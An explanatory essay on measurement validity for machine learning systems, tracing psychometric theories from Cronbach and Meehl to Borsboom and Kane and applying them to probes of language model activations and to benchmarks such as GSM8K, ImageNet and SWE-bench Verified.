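# Measurement validity when interpreting machine learning systems

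## What does it mean to measure a property of a trained model?

Measurement validity is the degree to which a measurement supports the claim drawn from it. Psychologists and social scientists developed the idea because they cannot directly measure most of what they study, such as intelligence or political ideology. Researchers who study machine learning systems now have much the same problem. They report that a model reasons well, has an agreeable personality, or has an internal map of the world. They base each claim on a number produced by some procedure, and the claim can be wrong even if they follow the procedure correctly.

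### Weights, activations and outputs

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable constants, called weights. In a language model, the function takes a piece of text and returns a probability for every possible next token (a word or a fragment of one). Training sets the weights, and *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025), a philosophical paper, describes the usual first stage. The network receives a stretch of text without its continuation and outputs its probabilities. A learning algorithm compares these with the token that came next in the original text, then adjusts the weights to reduce the error. After many repetitions, and often a further round of training on human preferences, the developers have a trained model. They do not write a rule for adding numbers or a list of capital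 cities into it at any stage.

A trained network's weights stay the same from one input to the next. Its activations are the intermediate numbers it computes in turning an input into an output, so they change with the input.

Researchers can measure a trained model behaviourally or internally. In behavioural measurement, a researcher chooses inputs, runs the model and scores only its outputs. Exam-style benchmarks and personality questionnaires both work this way. Internal measurement uses the model's activations. A researcher can record them and look for a relation to some property of the input, or change them partway through the computation and observe how the output changes.

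Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, did both with Llama-2, a family of language models with 7 to 70 billion weights. They ran 39,585 place names through each model and saved each layer's activations at the last token of the name, a list of 4,096 to 8,192 numbers depending on the model. They then fitted a probe (a small predictor, here a linear regression) to estimate latitude and longitude from those numbers. On places they had kept out of the fitting, the probe for the largest model accounted for about 91 per cent of the variation in the coordinates.

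For the second kind of internal measurement, the researchers picked one neuron in the smallest model, whose activation tracked the release dates of songs, films and books. They gave the model unfinished sentences saying that a certain work "was written in 19", fixed the neuron's activation at a series of values, and recorded the probabilities of the next token. Adjusting that one neuron could change the predicted decade for each work they tried. They measured the effect in the model's outputs, so this kind of internal experiment still ends in a behavioural measurement.

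### From a loose idea to a number

A construct is a property that a measurement is meant to capture but that nobody observes directly. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) gives the example of socioeconomic status, which researchers infer from visible things such as income, education and occupation. An operationalisation is the procedure that turns the construct into something countable. The simplest one here is to use income as the measure of status, but this understates the status of an artist with a large inheritance and a small salary. The instrument is whatever produces the number, which in this case is a tax record. For a trained model, it might be a benchmark, a probe, or a second model that grades the first one's answers.

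*Position* (Wallach, Desai and colleagues, 2025) describes how to get from a construct to a number, adapting a framework that the political scientists Adcock and Collier published in 2001. The framework has four levels. The first is the background concept, which includes all the meanings people attach to a word. The second is the systematised concept, an explicit definition that ties the word to things one can observe. The third is the instruments, and the fourth is the measurements. Keeping the explicit definition separate from the instruments matters because people can argue about a definition without knowing any statistics, while hardly anyone except the engineers can argue about a choice buried in a scoring script.

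Their running example is text that demeans social groups. Suppose a company wants to know how much of it a chatbot produces. The phrase covers every group and every way of demeaning one, so the company has to narrow it. It picks particular groups, and from the research literature it picks particular linguistic patterns, such as equating a group with an animal or with a disease. If *n*ₖ(*o*) is the number of times that pattern *k* occurs in an output *o*, the score of that output is

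D(*o*) = *n*₁(*o*) + *n*₂(*o*) + … + *n*ₘ(*o*)

for *m* patterns, and the score of a whole set of outputs is the sum of D(*o*) over the set. Annotators read the outputs and do the counting.

Errors can enter at every step. The list of patterns may omit slurs, or descriptions of disabled people as "inspirational", which an engineer might not think of but members of the group could point out. More careful counting does not fix such a gap. Even if the definition is good, the instrument may not match it. Crowdworkers may miss a pattern that a sociolinguist would catch, and Wallach and colleagues also describe a bug that drops one of the *n*ₖ from the sum, so that the total looks normal but leaves out, say, every comparison with a disease.

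The result also depends on which outputs are included. Estimating what an ordinary user is likely to see requires a sample of ordinary use. A sample of outputs that testers provoked with hostile prompts measures something different, even with the same formula and annotators. A chatbot that is not yet public has no ordinary use to sample. Replaying conversations from an older chatbot does not fix this, because what users type depends on what the system has just told them.

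The last step is to check the result. The obvious check is to compare the new instrument with an established one, but agreement between them can hide a fault they share. Jacobs and Wallach warn about this in software that scores defendants' risk of reoffending. Such a program may count arrests instead of crimes, and its scores would probably still agree with those of any other program that counts arrests.

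According to Wallach and colleagues, machine learning researchers tend to go straight from a background concept to a measurement instrument without first defining the concept precisely. For example, to measure how often a model regurgitates its training data, researchers have to decide how long a copied passage must be (perhaps 30 or 50 tokens) and whether a translation counts as a copy. If they don't write down a definition, they still make these decisions in their code, and two research groups can publish different rates of "regurgitation" without disagreeing about any fact.

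### Reliability and validity

Reliability is the degree to which repeated measurement gives the same result. Validity, again, is the degree to which the result supports the claim drawn from it. Jacobs and Wallach use the height of a person to show how measurement error works. Let *h* be the true height and let the *i*-th reading be

*ĥ*ᵢ = *h* + *ε*ᵢ

where *ε*ᵢ is a random error that averages zero. Individual readings scatter, but the mean of many readings approaches *h*. Now suppose that the person never takes off a pair of shoes with soles of thickness *b*. Each reading becomes *h* + *b* + *ε*ᵢ, and the mean approaches *h* + *b*. More readings make the answer steadier and bring it no closer to *h*. Repetition shows the size of the scatter and gives no hint of *b*.

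Poor reliability is the easier fault to notice. Jacobs and Wallach retell the case of Tim Clifford, a New York schoolteacher with 26 years of experience. A statistical model of teacher effectiveness rated him 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next. Nobody's teaching changes that much in a year, so the score evidently reflected something else.

The opposite case, high reliability with low validity, matters most for trained models. Suppose a developer wants to know whether a language model can add. She writes a test of 100 sums with two-digit numbers and runs it ten times, and the model gets every sum right each time. Later she finds that all 100 sums, with their answers, were in the model's training data.

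The score is perfectly reliable. What does it say about addition? Consider two models, one that carries out a general procedure for adding and one that has merely stored those 100 answers. Both would score 100 every time. In terms of probability,

P(adds | 100) / P(stored | 100) = [P(adds) / P(stored)] × [P(100 | adds) / P(100 | stored)]

and the last factor is 1/1. Whatever odds the developer would have given before the test, she should give the same odds after it. The ten repetitions add nothing, because they multiply the odds by 1 ten times over.

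There are 90 × 90 = 8,100 ordered pairs of two-digit numbers, so 8,000 sums remain. If she draws a new sample of 100 from those that never occurred in the training data, the first model should again get nearly everything right, while the second can only guess. In the chain above, her arithmetic and marking were fine, but her sample was flawed: she wanted to know about sums in general but sampled only sums from the training data. A perfect score on the new test would still leave open whether the model can add ten-digit numbers, which most people would include in "can add". That question concerns her definition, so testing more two-digit sums will not answer it.

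The original score is good evidence that the model answers those 100 sums correctly, which is enough for a shop that only ever needs those sums. So it makes little sense to call a test valid without naming the claim and the circumstances. Wallach and colleagues insist on this, and hold that anyone who moves an instrument to a new setting has to examine its validity again.

Real cases are usually less clear-cut than this one. Wallach and colleagues mention earlier work in which a model's scores for mathematical reasoning correlated with how often particular numbers occurred in its training data. Such a correlation means that the scores reflect something besides reasoning, though it is hard to say how much. The model need not have stored every answer for the correlation to appear.

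### Why access to the weights does not settle the matter

Researchers can inspect every part of a trained model, but they still lack an understanding of how it works. With the weights, they can compute every number in the model, whereas a psychologist cannot look inside a student's head to see how the student adds. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a paper about research that tries to explain networks by their internal workings, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) stress how unusual this access is. Observations of a network are exact, experiments on it repeat perfectly, and the experimenter can alter any part at any moment. They compare the experimenter to a physicist who could see and move every atom in the universe.

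In 1982, the vision scientist David Marr set out three levels at which a system can be described. The computational level covers what problem the system solves and why its strategy suits the problem. The algorithmic level covers the steps it follows and the form in which it holds information. The implementation level covers how the hardware carries out those steps. For a neural network, the implementation is a long series of matrix multiplications, and researchers know essentially everything about it. Claims such as "this model adds by carrying digits" and "this model represents location" belong to the upper two levels. The matrix entries aren't labeled with such descriptions, so a person has to propose one and then find evidence for it.

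The map of place names shows how wide the gap can be. Every activation in that experiment was exact, and anyone with the same model and data can recompute the 91 per cent. Gurnee and Tegmark themselves pointed out another way to get a high figure. Suppose the model holds nothing about geography except which country each place is in, and let *m*(*x*, *c*) be 1 if place *x* lies in country *c* and 0 otherwise. A linear probe can then learn

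latitude(*x*) ≈ Σ λ(*c*) × *m*(*x*, *c*), summed over all countries *c*

where λ(*c*) is the latitude of the middle of country *c*. Every French town lands in the middle of France, which is not far off on the scale of the globe. In that case the map is in the probe, which learned the values λ(*c*) from the researchers' own coordinates, and the model has only a list of memberships. Gurnee and Tegmark tried to tell the two apart by fitting probes with whole countries left out, and they took the outcome as weak evidence that the model does hold spatial features.

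The vocabulary of the social sciences also applies inside the network. "Representation of location" is a construct, the regression is its operationalisation, the probe is the instrument, and 91 per cent is a reliable number whose validity is in doubt. *Same Outcome, Different Readout* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines a pattern of activations that seems to register good and bad outcomes, and treats what the pattern stands for as a question of construct validity. The paper's reason is that a pattern can be easy to read, and can change behaviour when someone manipulates it, while still mixing several correlated features.

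One question is how to judge validity when there is no true value to compare a number with. Theorists of measurement give rival answers. Another is how the researcher's choices affect the result. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) argue that every inference about a network's mechanisms depends in part on how the researcher chose to measure. Those choices rest on an interpretive framework, which is a prior decision about which questions to ask, which explanations to allow and how to score error. Two competent researchers with different frameworks might study the same weights and find different properties, and it is not obvious that either would have made a mistake.

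## What makes a measurement valid?

You can check a kitchen scale with a known weight, but you can't check a test of anxiety or reasoning ability this way, because nobody has a sample of either whose true amount is already known. Psychologists have argued since the 1950s about what "valid" can mean for such tests. They disagree about which evidence to collect, and about whether validity is a fact about a test, which could hold without anyone knowing it, or a judgement about how well people have argued for the conclusions they draw from its scores.

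### The nomological network

In the 1950s, testers often validated a test by correlating it with a criterion, an outcome they cared about and could record. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) dealt with cases where no criterion is good enough. For example, a psychologist may want to know whether patients who count the dots in a test figure are showing "compulsive rigidity". A psychiatrist's judgment of which patients are rigid may be no better a sign than the counting. The psychiatrist may have called one man rigid partly because he straightened a desk blotter.

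They answered that a construct gets its meaning from the laws in which it occurs. They called the system of laws a nomological network, from the Greek word for law. A law may connect two observables, two constructs, or a construct and an observable, but at least some of the laws must involve observables. The researcher adds to this network the claim that a test reflects the construct, derives a prediction, and collects data to check it.

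Cronbach and Meehl imagine a test X whose scores correlate 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed a psychology exam. Someone who only wants to predict sweating doesn't need to interpret the correlation, but someone who claims that X measures proneness to anxiety has to consider whether it measures academic ambition instead. In their example, X also correlates 0.45 with how tense the students seem to their fraternity brothers and 0.68 with an existing anxiety scale, but hardly at all with social class or career aims. A test of academic ambition should correlate with class and career aims, so the near-zero correlations are evidence against that explanation.

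They doubted that a single number could express a test's validity, but they showed how to put bounds on it. The square of a correlation is the share of variance that two measures have in common. Suppose creativity is defined as independent of knowledge, and a supposed creativity test correlates 0.40 with a test of arithmetic knowledge. Then at least 0.40² = 16 per cent of the reliable variance in the creativity test's scores is unrelated to creativity. If the test also correlates 0.60 with performance on a laboratory puzzle that takes some creativity, a rough lower bound on the share that is related to creativity is 0.60² = 36 per cent. Creativity would then account for between 36 and 84 per cent of the reliable variance. The lower figure is tentative because the test and the puzzle might share something other than creativity.

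A network also explains how a test can become more trustworthy than the criterion it was first checked against. People first judged heat by touch, and mercury thermometers were worth attention because their readings roughly agreed with touch. The thermometers then proved more consistent than touch. For example, samples of the same material melted at nearly the same reading. Physicists eventually developed a theory of why mercury expands when heated, and people no longer use touch to correct a thermometer.

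A failed prediction is harder to interpret. The test may not measure the construct, the network may be wrong, or the experiment may have been flawed, and the result does not show which. Cronbach and Meehl let the researcher choose what to revise, as long as she tests the revision on fresh data. They also saw that people with different networks will disagree about the same evidence. If one psychologist uses "aggressiveness" to mean only open assault and another includes repressed hostility, the second can conclude from a study that a test measures aggressiveness while the first concludes from the same study that it doesn't.

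The larger problem is that psychologists seldom have a real nomological network. In his dissertation, *Conceptual Issues in Psychological Measurement*, Borsboom calls what they have "nomological sketchwork". According to Schimmack in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology*, few researchers follow Cronbach and Meehl's advice, so the construct validity of many popular measures is unknown.

### Agreement between methods

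In 1959 the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed a check that needs much less theory. The researcher measures at least two traits, each by at least two methods, and correlates all the measures with one another. Measures of the same trait should agree even when they use different methods, which is called convergent validity. Measures of different traits should not agree too closely, even when they use the same method, which is called discriminant validity.

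In this invented example, a researcher gives 50 language models an arithmetic test and a reading test, each in a multiple-choice version and a written-answer version. The figures in brackets are reliabilities, the correlation of each test with a repeat of itself.

| | Arithmetic, choice | Reading, choice | Arithmetic, written | Reading, written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic, choice | (0.90) | | | |
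| Reading, choice | 0.70 | (0.88) | | |
| Arithmetic, written | 0.45 | 0.20 | (0.92) | |
| Reading, written | 0.22 | 0.40 | 0.65 | (0.85) |

Each test is reliable, but multiple-choice arithmetic correlates much more strongly with multiple-choice reading (0.70) than with the other arithmetic test (0.45). A model's score therefore depends more on the format of the question than on the skill named in the test's title. The correlation between the two arithmetic tests would not reveal this by itself.

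We can roughly estimate how much the skill and the format each contribute by assuming that each score is a sum of independent parts: general ability, the particular skill, the format, and random error. Tests that share neither skill nor format then correlate only through general ability, which accounts for about 0.21 of the variance (the average of 0.20 and 0.22). Tests of the same skill in different formats have an average correlation of 0.425, so the skill adds about 0.215. Tests of different skills in the same format average 0.675, so the format adds about 0.465, more than twice as much as the skill. If the same-skill correlations had been 0.70 and 0.65 and the same-format correlations 0.45 and 0.40, the table would have been good evidence for two distinct skills.

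Checking whether two methods agree can mislead if they share a fault. Two programs for predicting crime, for example, may agree but measure the wrong thing because both count arrests rather than crimes. The check also requires scores from multiple models, because a researcher can't correlate the methods using scores from only one.

### One judgement about interpretation and use

By the 1980s, testers commonly spoke of content validity, criterion validity and construct validity as if a test could have one and lack another. Samuel Messick combined them in a 1989 definition, which Larroulet Philippi (2020) quotes in *Valid for What?*. He defined validity as a single overall judgement of how far evidence and theory support the inferences people draw from test scores and the actions they take based on them. This judgement covers both the evidence about what the scores mean and the likely consequences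 of using the test.

*Measuring the Nonexistent* (Zhao, 2023) retells a case that shows why someone might count consequences as part of validity. Suppose students give up humanities courses for science courses to raise their scores on the MCAT, an entrance exam for American medical schools. Suppose also that the exam then becomes worse at predicting who will do well in medical school, even though its questions haven't changed. If validity concerns how the exam is used, the exam has become less valid. If it is instead a relation between the exam and some real aptitude, it is less clear what has happened, although one could answer that the population of test-takers has changed.

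Messick's definition makes validation a very large job, since almost any fact about a test could bear on its validity. Borsboom's more basic complaint is that Messick applied the concept of validity even to psychological attributes that he accepted were not real. Borsboom cannot see how anyone could ask whether a test measures intelligence if intelligence does not exist.

### The causal account

Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004), in *The Concept of Validity*, gave a much shorter definition. They count a test as a valid measure of an attribute when

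(a) there really is such an attribute, and

(b) differences in it cause differences in the results of the test.

Borsboom's dissertation argues by elimination that a test is valid if and only if the thing it is meant to measure exists and affects the outcome. A test cannot measure something that does not exist. If the thing exists but does not affect the outcome, the test measures something else or nothing. The dissertation concludes that the test is valid in every other case.

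In the dissertation, Borsboom also asks what would make the sentence "IQ tests measure intelligence" true under older theories of measurement. In classical test theory, a person's true score is the average they would get over endless repetitions of the test. If intelligence is just that average, the sentence is true by definition, because every test, however bad, perfectly measures its own true score. Defining measurement as correlation also fails, because almost everything correlates with everything else to some extent, so every test would measure almost everything. Borsboom concludes that a theory of validity needs a real attribute and a causal relation between differences in the attribute and differences in the scores.

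This separates validity from validation, a distinction Larroulet Philippi compares to the one between a true belief and a justified one. A test may measure depression even if nobody has shown that it does, and a careful researcher may be justified in trusting a depression test that actually measures something else. On this view, Messick defined validation rather than validity.

Cronbach and Meehl would have a researcher study how the construct relates to other constructs, but under their causal account, Borsboom and colleagues would have her study the process by which the attribute affects the scores. For a thermometer, that means explaining how heat makes mercury expand. For an IQ test, it would mean explaining what happens between a person reading a question and ticking an answer, which psychologists mostly can't do.

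### Arguments from scores, and validity before existence

Michael Kane, a specialist in educational testing, took nearly the opposite approach in a 2013 paper, starting from the claim that someone wants to make. For example, a university that uses an entrance exam to admit a student goes from her answers to a score, from the score to how she would do on similar questions, from there to how she would cope with university work, and finally to a decision. On Kane's argument-based account, each step needs its own justification. Consistent marking supports the step from answers to score, but not the later ones.

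The idea has roots in Cronbach and Meehl, who wrote that "one does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences." Zhao reports that the main American professional associations for testing adopted it in their 2014 *Standards*, which call it "incorrect to use the unqualified phrase 'the validity of the test.'" Some court decisions follow similar reasoning. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), the US Supreme Court ruled against a company that used intelligence tests to choose people for better jobs, reasoning that an employer's tests should assess people as employees, not people in general.

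Zhao goes further and argues that a measurement can be valid before anyone claims that the attribute exists. Consider a company that surveys its customers to find out whether a change of service will raise satisfaction and, in the end, profit. If profits rise as the survey's designers promised, Zhao would call the survey valid for that use, even if nobody has decided whether each customer has a definite quantity of satisfaction. Researchers can make stronger claims as the evidence grows. If several useful tests seem to need a common explanation, they can build a theory that posits a construct, and if the theory is powerful enough, they can argue that the construct is real.

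Zhao argues that measurers often alter what they measure. German foresters who wanted a predictable timber yield replanted their forests to make the trees easier to count. The counts were then accurate, but only because the foresters had changed the forests to suit the method. Even a census depends on someone deciding whether to count tourists, soldiers, and people with two homes.

Both approaches let a tester get on with work that the causal account might delay for decades. But the next user then learns very little from the word "valid", which Zhao accepts. A survey that worked for one company may fail at another, and nobody can predict this without a theory of why it worked. Zhao's account works best where success is easy to observe, as it is with profit. Success is harder to establish for an entrance exam, which is useful if the students it selects do well. The university judges that by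 their grades, which also have to be validated. Cronbach and Meehl had already written of the "infinite frustration" of checking every criterion against a further one.

### Two verdicts on the addition test

The developer's 100 two-digit sums, which turned out to be in the model's training data, can be a valid test for one population of models and an invalid test for another. On the causal account, the test is valid if differences in the ability to add produce differences in the score. This condition holds among models whose training data didn't include the sums, since only those that can add would do well. But models that have memorised the sums all get 100, whether or not they can add.

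On the argument-based account, the developer first has to say what she wants to claim. Despite the leak, she can still claim that the model will keep getting those 100 sums right, which would be enough for the shop. But the leak removes her justification for generalizing from those results to two-digit sums in general.

So far the two accounts differ mostly in wording. A causal theorist can say that the shop is measuring another attribute, the ability to answer those particular sums, and that the test measures it very well. The accounts lead to different verdicts when the available evidence supports a false interpretation. Suppose the developer had searched the training data for copies of the sums before she ran the test, but her software looked for "47 + 35" and missed "47 plus 35". She finds no copies and reports that the model can add. On the causal account, her test was invalid from the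 start. On the argument-based account, where validity is the degree of support for an interpretation, her interpretation had decent support at the time and lost it when someone found the copies. Most people would say that she thought her test was valid and was wrong, which fits the causal account better.

The argument-based account does better if the model has no single procedure for adding. The model might, for example, have memorized the small sums, use a trick for numbers ending in zero, and estimate the rest. Someone who holds the causal account must then establish whether there is one ability to add, whose variations cause the scores, before she can call any addition test valid. Kane would let her draw a random sample from all 8,100 pairs and estimate the share that the model gets right, which requires some statistics but no view about how the model adds.

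The accounts also differ over whether validity depends on how a score is used. Suppose the model gets 97 out of 100 on a fresh test. That may be good enough for a homework helper but far too low for adding up drug doses in a hospital. A causal theorist would say that the test measures the same thing in both cases and is equally valid in both. Kane would count the decision to use the model as a further step that needs its own justification, which the hospital doesn't have.

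### Can the causal account leave out the purpose?

Borsboom and colleagues wanted validity to be a fact that does not vary with anyone's aims. Larroulet Philippi argues that no causal definition can achieve this, and that validity depends on the researcher's purpose as well as on circumstances. Some dependence on circumstances is easy to accept. A mercury thermometer stops working when the mercury freezes, and psychologists do not assume that an anxiety scale they validated in France will work in Chile.

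A causal definition of validity has to specify how much of the variation in scores the attribute must cause. If every difference in the attribute must affect the scores, and nothing else may, then practically no test in the human sciences is valid. An intelligence test, for example, has too few questions to detect small differences in intelligence, and mood and motivation also affect the scores. If only some differences need to have some effect, then far too many measurements are valid. A survey of leisure travel would be a valid measure of intelligence if intelligence slightly affects income and income affects how often people travel for pleasure.

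Different uses of a measurement need different thresholds for validity, so no single threshold between these extremes works. The Hamilton Depression Rating Scale has 17 questions, some of them about sleep. Under suitable conditions, it can show that depression is more common in one region than another. In a drug trial it can mislead, because a sleeping pill that does nothing for depression would still improve the score.

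Could one at least rank tests by how strongly the attribute affects them? Larroulet Philippi considers a measure from the philosopher Ellery Eells. For a test that gives a yes-or-no answer about depression,

strength = P(yes | depressed) − P(yes | not depressed) = sensitivity + specificity − 1

where sensitivity is the share of depressed people whom the test flags and specificity is the share of other people whom it clears. Take 1,000 people, of whom 100 are depressed. Test A flags all 100, along with 360 of the other 900. Test B flags only 60 people, all of them depressed. The strength of A is 1.00 + 0.60 − 1 = 0.60, and the strength of B is 0.60 + 1.00 − 1 = 0.60. A doctor who wants to rule depression out should use A, because all 540 people it clears are well. A doctor who wants to confirm it should use B. (Larroulet Philippi's own figures for this point describe tests with a strength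 of zero, which a causal theorist could dismiss as not measuring depression at all. A and B avoid that problem.)

The best reply for the causal side is that being valid is different from being good. Both tests measure depression, and which is better depends on the doctor's purpose. Larroulet Philippi anticipates this reply. He sees no use for a label that covers poor tests as well as good ones, and he objects that his critics would have to call a biased test valid.

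The label is still useful. Ranking A and B for a purpose assumes that some people are depressed and that both tests respond to depression, which must be settled first. Researchers also need to know whether the link between an attribute and a test is weak or absent. A longer exam will reduce the effect of luck if ability has some effect on the score, but more testing is useless if ability has none, as with the memorised sums.

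The reply is less convincing for the travel survey. Collecting more travel records will not separate the effect of intelligence from that of inherited money. To exclude such cases, a causal theorist must also limit the influence of other causes, and it is hard to see how to set that limit without asking what the measurement is for. So Larroulet Philippi seems right that how good a test has to be depends on its purpose, but Borsboom and colleagues can still hold that some tests do not measure the attribute at all, whatever their purpose.

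### What this asks of someone who measures a model

Imagine that a company wants to report how honest its chatbot is, and that it has graders score 500 of the chatbot's answers.

Following Cronbach and Meehl, the company would write down testable predictions about what honesty should and shouldn't correlate with. An honest chatbot should give the same factual answer whether or not the user has hinted at the answer they hope for, and its honesty score should not rise merely because it knows more facts. But nobody has a well-supported set of laws about honesty in chatbots, so when a prediction fails, it will often be unclear whether the test or the supposed law is wrong.

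Campbell and Fiske's check would require a second way of measuring honesty, a second trait such as factual knowledge, and enough models to compute correlations. Messick would ask the company to consider how its engineers will use the score. If they train the chatbot on similar questions, the score may rise while the chatbot's conduct elsewhere stays the same. Cronbach and Meehl discuss the same problem with coaching. If coaching raises test scores but leaves schoolwork unchanged, the test is a poor measure of intellectual ability.

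Under Kane's account, the company would spell out each step in its reasoning, from the graders' marks to a score, from the 500 answers to the chatbot's answers in general, from those to honesty, and from honesty to a decision such as whether to release the chatbot. If the company only wants fewer complaints about false statements, it could follow Zhao by checking whether better scores lead to fewer complaints and leaving for later whether chatbots have a trait of honesty.

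The causal account requires the most. The company has to say what honesty in a chatbot consists of and show that changes in it change the score. A single score from one model shows no variation, so the company would need to compare several versions of the chatbot, or alter one and test it again. Psychologists can rarely do this with people, but researchers can change a trained model's activations directly and watch the output, as Gurnee and Tegmark did with the neuron that tracked dates. They would still need evidence that they had changed the chatbot's honesty, and not its politeness or how often it declines to answer.

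## Does a benchmark measure the ability it is named after?

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers, and its designers usually describe it as measuring something broader than those tasks. GSM8K, for example, consists of school math word problems. A model gets a point when its final answer matches the answer key, and the designers treat the total as a measure of multi-step mathematical reasoning. Most people would accept a child's high score on the same problems as evidence of that ability, but before accepting a language model's, they should ask how the designers picked the problems and whether the model saw them in training.

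### What 445 benchmark papers report

Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed how benchmark designers support such descriptions. They began with 46,114 articles published between 2018 and 2024 in the proceedings of six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. They searched titles and abstracts for "benchmark" together with "LLM" (large language model) or "language model", which left 2,189 articles. They then used a language model, GPT-4o mini, to discard off-topic articles, which left 522. Twenty-nine specialists read these and kept 445 that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one.

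For each article, a reviewer recorded what the designers wanted to measure, which tasks they set, how they scored the answers and what they claimed. In 78.2 per cent of articles, the designers defined what they wanted to measure. The reviewers judged 47.8 per cent of those definitions to be contested, as with the "harmlessness" of a chatbot. So about 41 per cent of all articles (0.782 × 0.522) had a definition that most researchers would accept.

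Many designers also chose their items for convenience. In 12.3 per cent of articles they took every item from data that happened to be available, and in another 27.0 per cent they took some items that way. For example, a benchmark might reuse questions from the AIME, an American mathematics contest. The contest bans calculators, so its organisers choose numbers that people can handle on paper. The benchmark's scores therefore won't predict how a model does with larger numbers, where language models make more mistakes. Designers drew at least some of their items at random from a defined range of tasks in only 17.1 per cent of articles.

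Only 53.4 per cent of the articles offered any evidence that the benchmark measured what it was meant to measure, and just 16.0 per cent used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 randomly sampled questions correctly. The standard error of its score is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 100) = 0.04, or 4 points, so another model that scores 83 may be no better.

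These percentages are rough. Two reviewers coded 46 of the articles, and their agreement averaged 0.524 on a scale where 0 is what guessing would give and 1 is perfect. On a yes-or-no question, that means giving the same answer about 76 per cent of the time, because (0.76 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.52. Still, this much disagreement could hardly turn 16 per cent into a majority. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies publish without peer review.

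Bean and colleagues drew up an eight-part checklist from these results. Designers should define the ability and say what they exclude from it. They should keep other skills, such as following a strict output format, from affecting the score, and sample items that represent the range of tasks. They should state the limits of any data they reuse, check for leaks into training data, report uncertainty, and study the errors that models make. Finally, they should openly argue that the benchmark measures the ability. Studying errors is a direct check on validity. If models lose most of their points on a reasoning test by writing "12 apples" where the answer key has "12", the test is largely measuring formatting.

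GSM8K does fairly well on this checklist. Its designers had people write the problems from scratch, and they gave their model a calculator so that arithmetic slips would not count as failures of reasoning. But they did not analyse errors, and models later did markedly worse on a new set of similar problems, probably because the original ones had leaked into training data. Bean and colleagues consider GSM8K generally valid for school mathematics, but they think treating its scores as a measure of logical reasoning needs further argument.

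### The steps between a score and a claim

Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, break the move from a score to a scientific claim into smaller inferences, each with its own conditions. They follow the argument-based account of validity, on which a measurement supports a claim only together with further assumptions:

M(F) ∧ A → I

Here M(F) stands for the scores of a set of models F, A for the assumptions, and I for the claim.

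| Step | What the researcher infers | What has to hold |
|---|---|---|
| Generalisation | The model would score the same on new items of the same kind | The model is independent of the test items; the items are independent samples from one source; there are enough of them |
| Extrapolation | It would score the same on other benchmarks for the task | Performance is stable across related problems and data; scores under one scoring rule are informative about scores under others |
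| Conceptualisation | The score reflects the task in general | The benchmark captures the essentials of the task; the items cover its categories; the scoring rule reflects success |
| Predictability | No model could do better | Researchers have tried varied models with enough data; they have measured the relevant features |
| Decision | Someone should act on the score | The decision rule suits the goal, is fair to subgroups and has no harmful wider effects |

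Generalisation has an exact mathematical form. For a model *f* and *n* test items, each with an input *x*ᵢ and a correct answer *y*ᵢ, the observed error is

R̂(*f*) = (1/*n*) × Σ ℓ(*f*(*x*ᵢ), *y*ᵢ)

where ℓ is the penalty for answering *f*(*x*ᵢ) when the correct answer is *y*ᵢ. The researcher wants to know the expected error, R(*f*) = E[ℓ(*f*(X), Y)], which is the average penalty over everything the source could produce. If the conditions for generalisation hold, the law of large numbers ensures that R̂ approaches R as *n* grows. The other steps need evidence from outside the benchmark, and conceptualisation depends mostly on argument.

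Their main example is ImageNet, a collection of photographs that computer vision researchers used as a benchmark in the 2010s. A model has to assign each photograph to one of 1,000 classes. Between 2010 and 2015, the best reported error rate fell from 28.2 to 3.57 per cent. This drop could mean that models got better at classifying images in general, or only at classifying the images in ImageNet.

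Researchers had tried out methods on the same test images for years and kept what worked, so their models were not independent of the test. In 2019 Recht and colleagues collected new images by the original procedure, and models did about 11 to 14 per cent worse on them. The team attributed the drop to subtle differences between the old and new images rather than to researchers fitting their methods to the old ones, because the drop was smaller for newer models, whose designers had had longer to adapt to the test. The ranking of the models stayed the same.

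Kornblith and colleagues tested 16 ImageNet models on other classification tasks and found that the models ranked in almost the same order as on ImageNet. But error rates vary a great deal between data sets, and even small distortions of the images make them rise sharply.

ImageNet's labels and scoring rule create problems for conceptualisation. Each photograph has only one label, though roughly 20 per cent could reasonably have several, so the official rule compensates by allowing the model five guesses. A model that guesses "miniature schnauzer", "tiger", "pirate", "shovel" and "fan" for a miniature schnauzer gets full marks, while one that guesses two other kinds of schnauzer, an Irish terrier, a mailbox and a street sign gets none. Freiesleben and Zezulka conclude that ImageNet is poor evidence about error rates in general but good evidence about which models are better.

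### Tests that reject correct answers

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems that OpenAI published in 2024. Each comes from a bug that developers reported and fixed in open-source software. The model receives the bug report and the code as it stood before the fix, and must write a fix that passes tests it can't see. OpenAI had three engineers check each of 1,699 candidates from an older set, then picked the 500 from those.

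OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a second check. The best score had risen only from 74.9 to 80.9 per cent in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures came from the models or from the problems. It had at least six engineers examine each of 138 problems that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts.

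They found serious faults in at least 59.4 per cent of these problems. In 35.5 per cent, the tests required details that a correct repair doesn't need. One test, for example, loads a function called "get_annotation", which the problem description never mentions, so a correct repair that uses a different name fails. In 18.8 per cent, the tests checked for things that were not in the description. One of those problems came from a repair of three bugs, but the description given to the model covered only one. The remaining 5.1 per cent had other faults.

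This doesn't mean that 59.4 per cent of the benchmark is faulty. The engineers found about

0.594 × 138 ≈ 82

faulty problems, and 82 / 500 is about 16 per cent. OpenAI audited problems that o3 often failed, and a problem whose tests reject correct repairs is much more likely to be among them. The true share could be higher than 16 per cent, because the other 362 problems may contain faults too. Some of their tests may be so lax that they accept wrong repairs. An audit of failures is a poor way to find lax tests, since a lax test produces passes.

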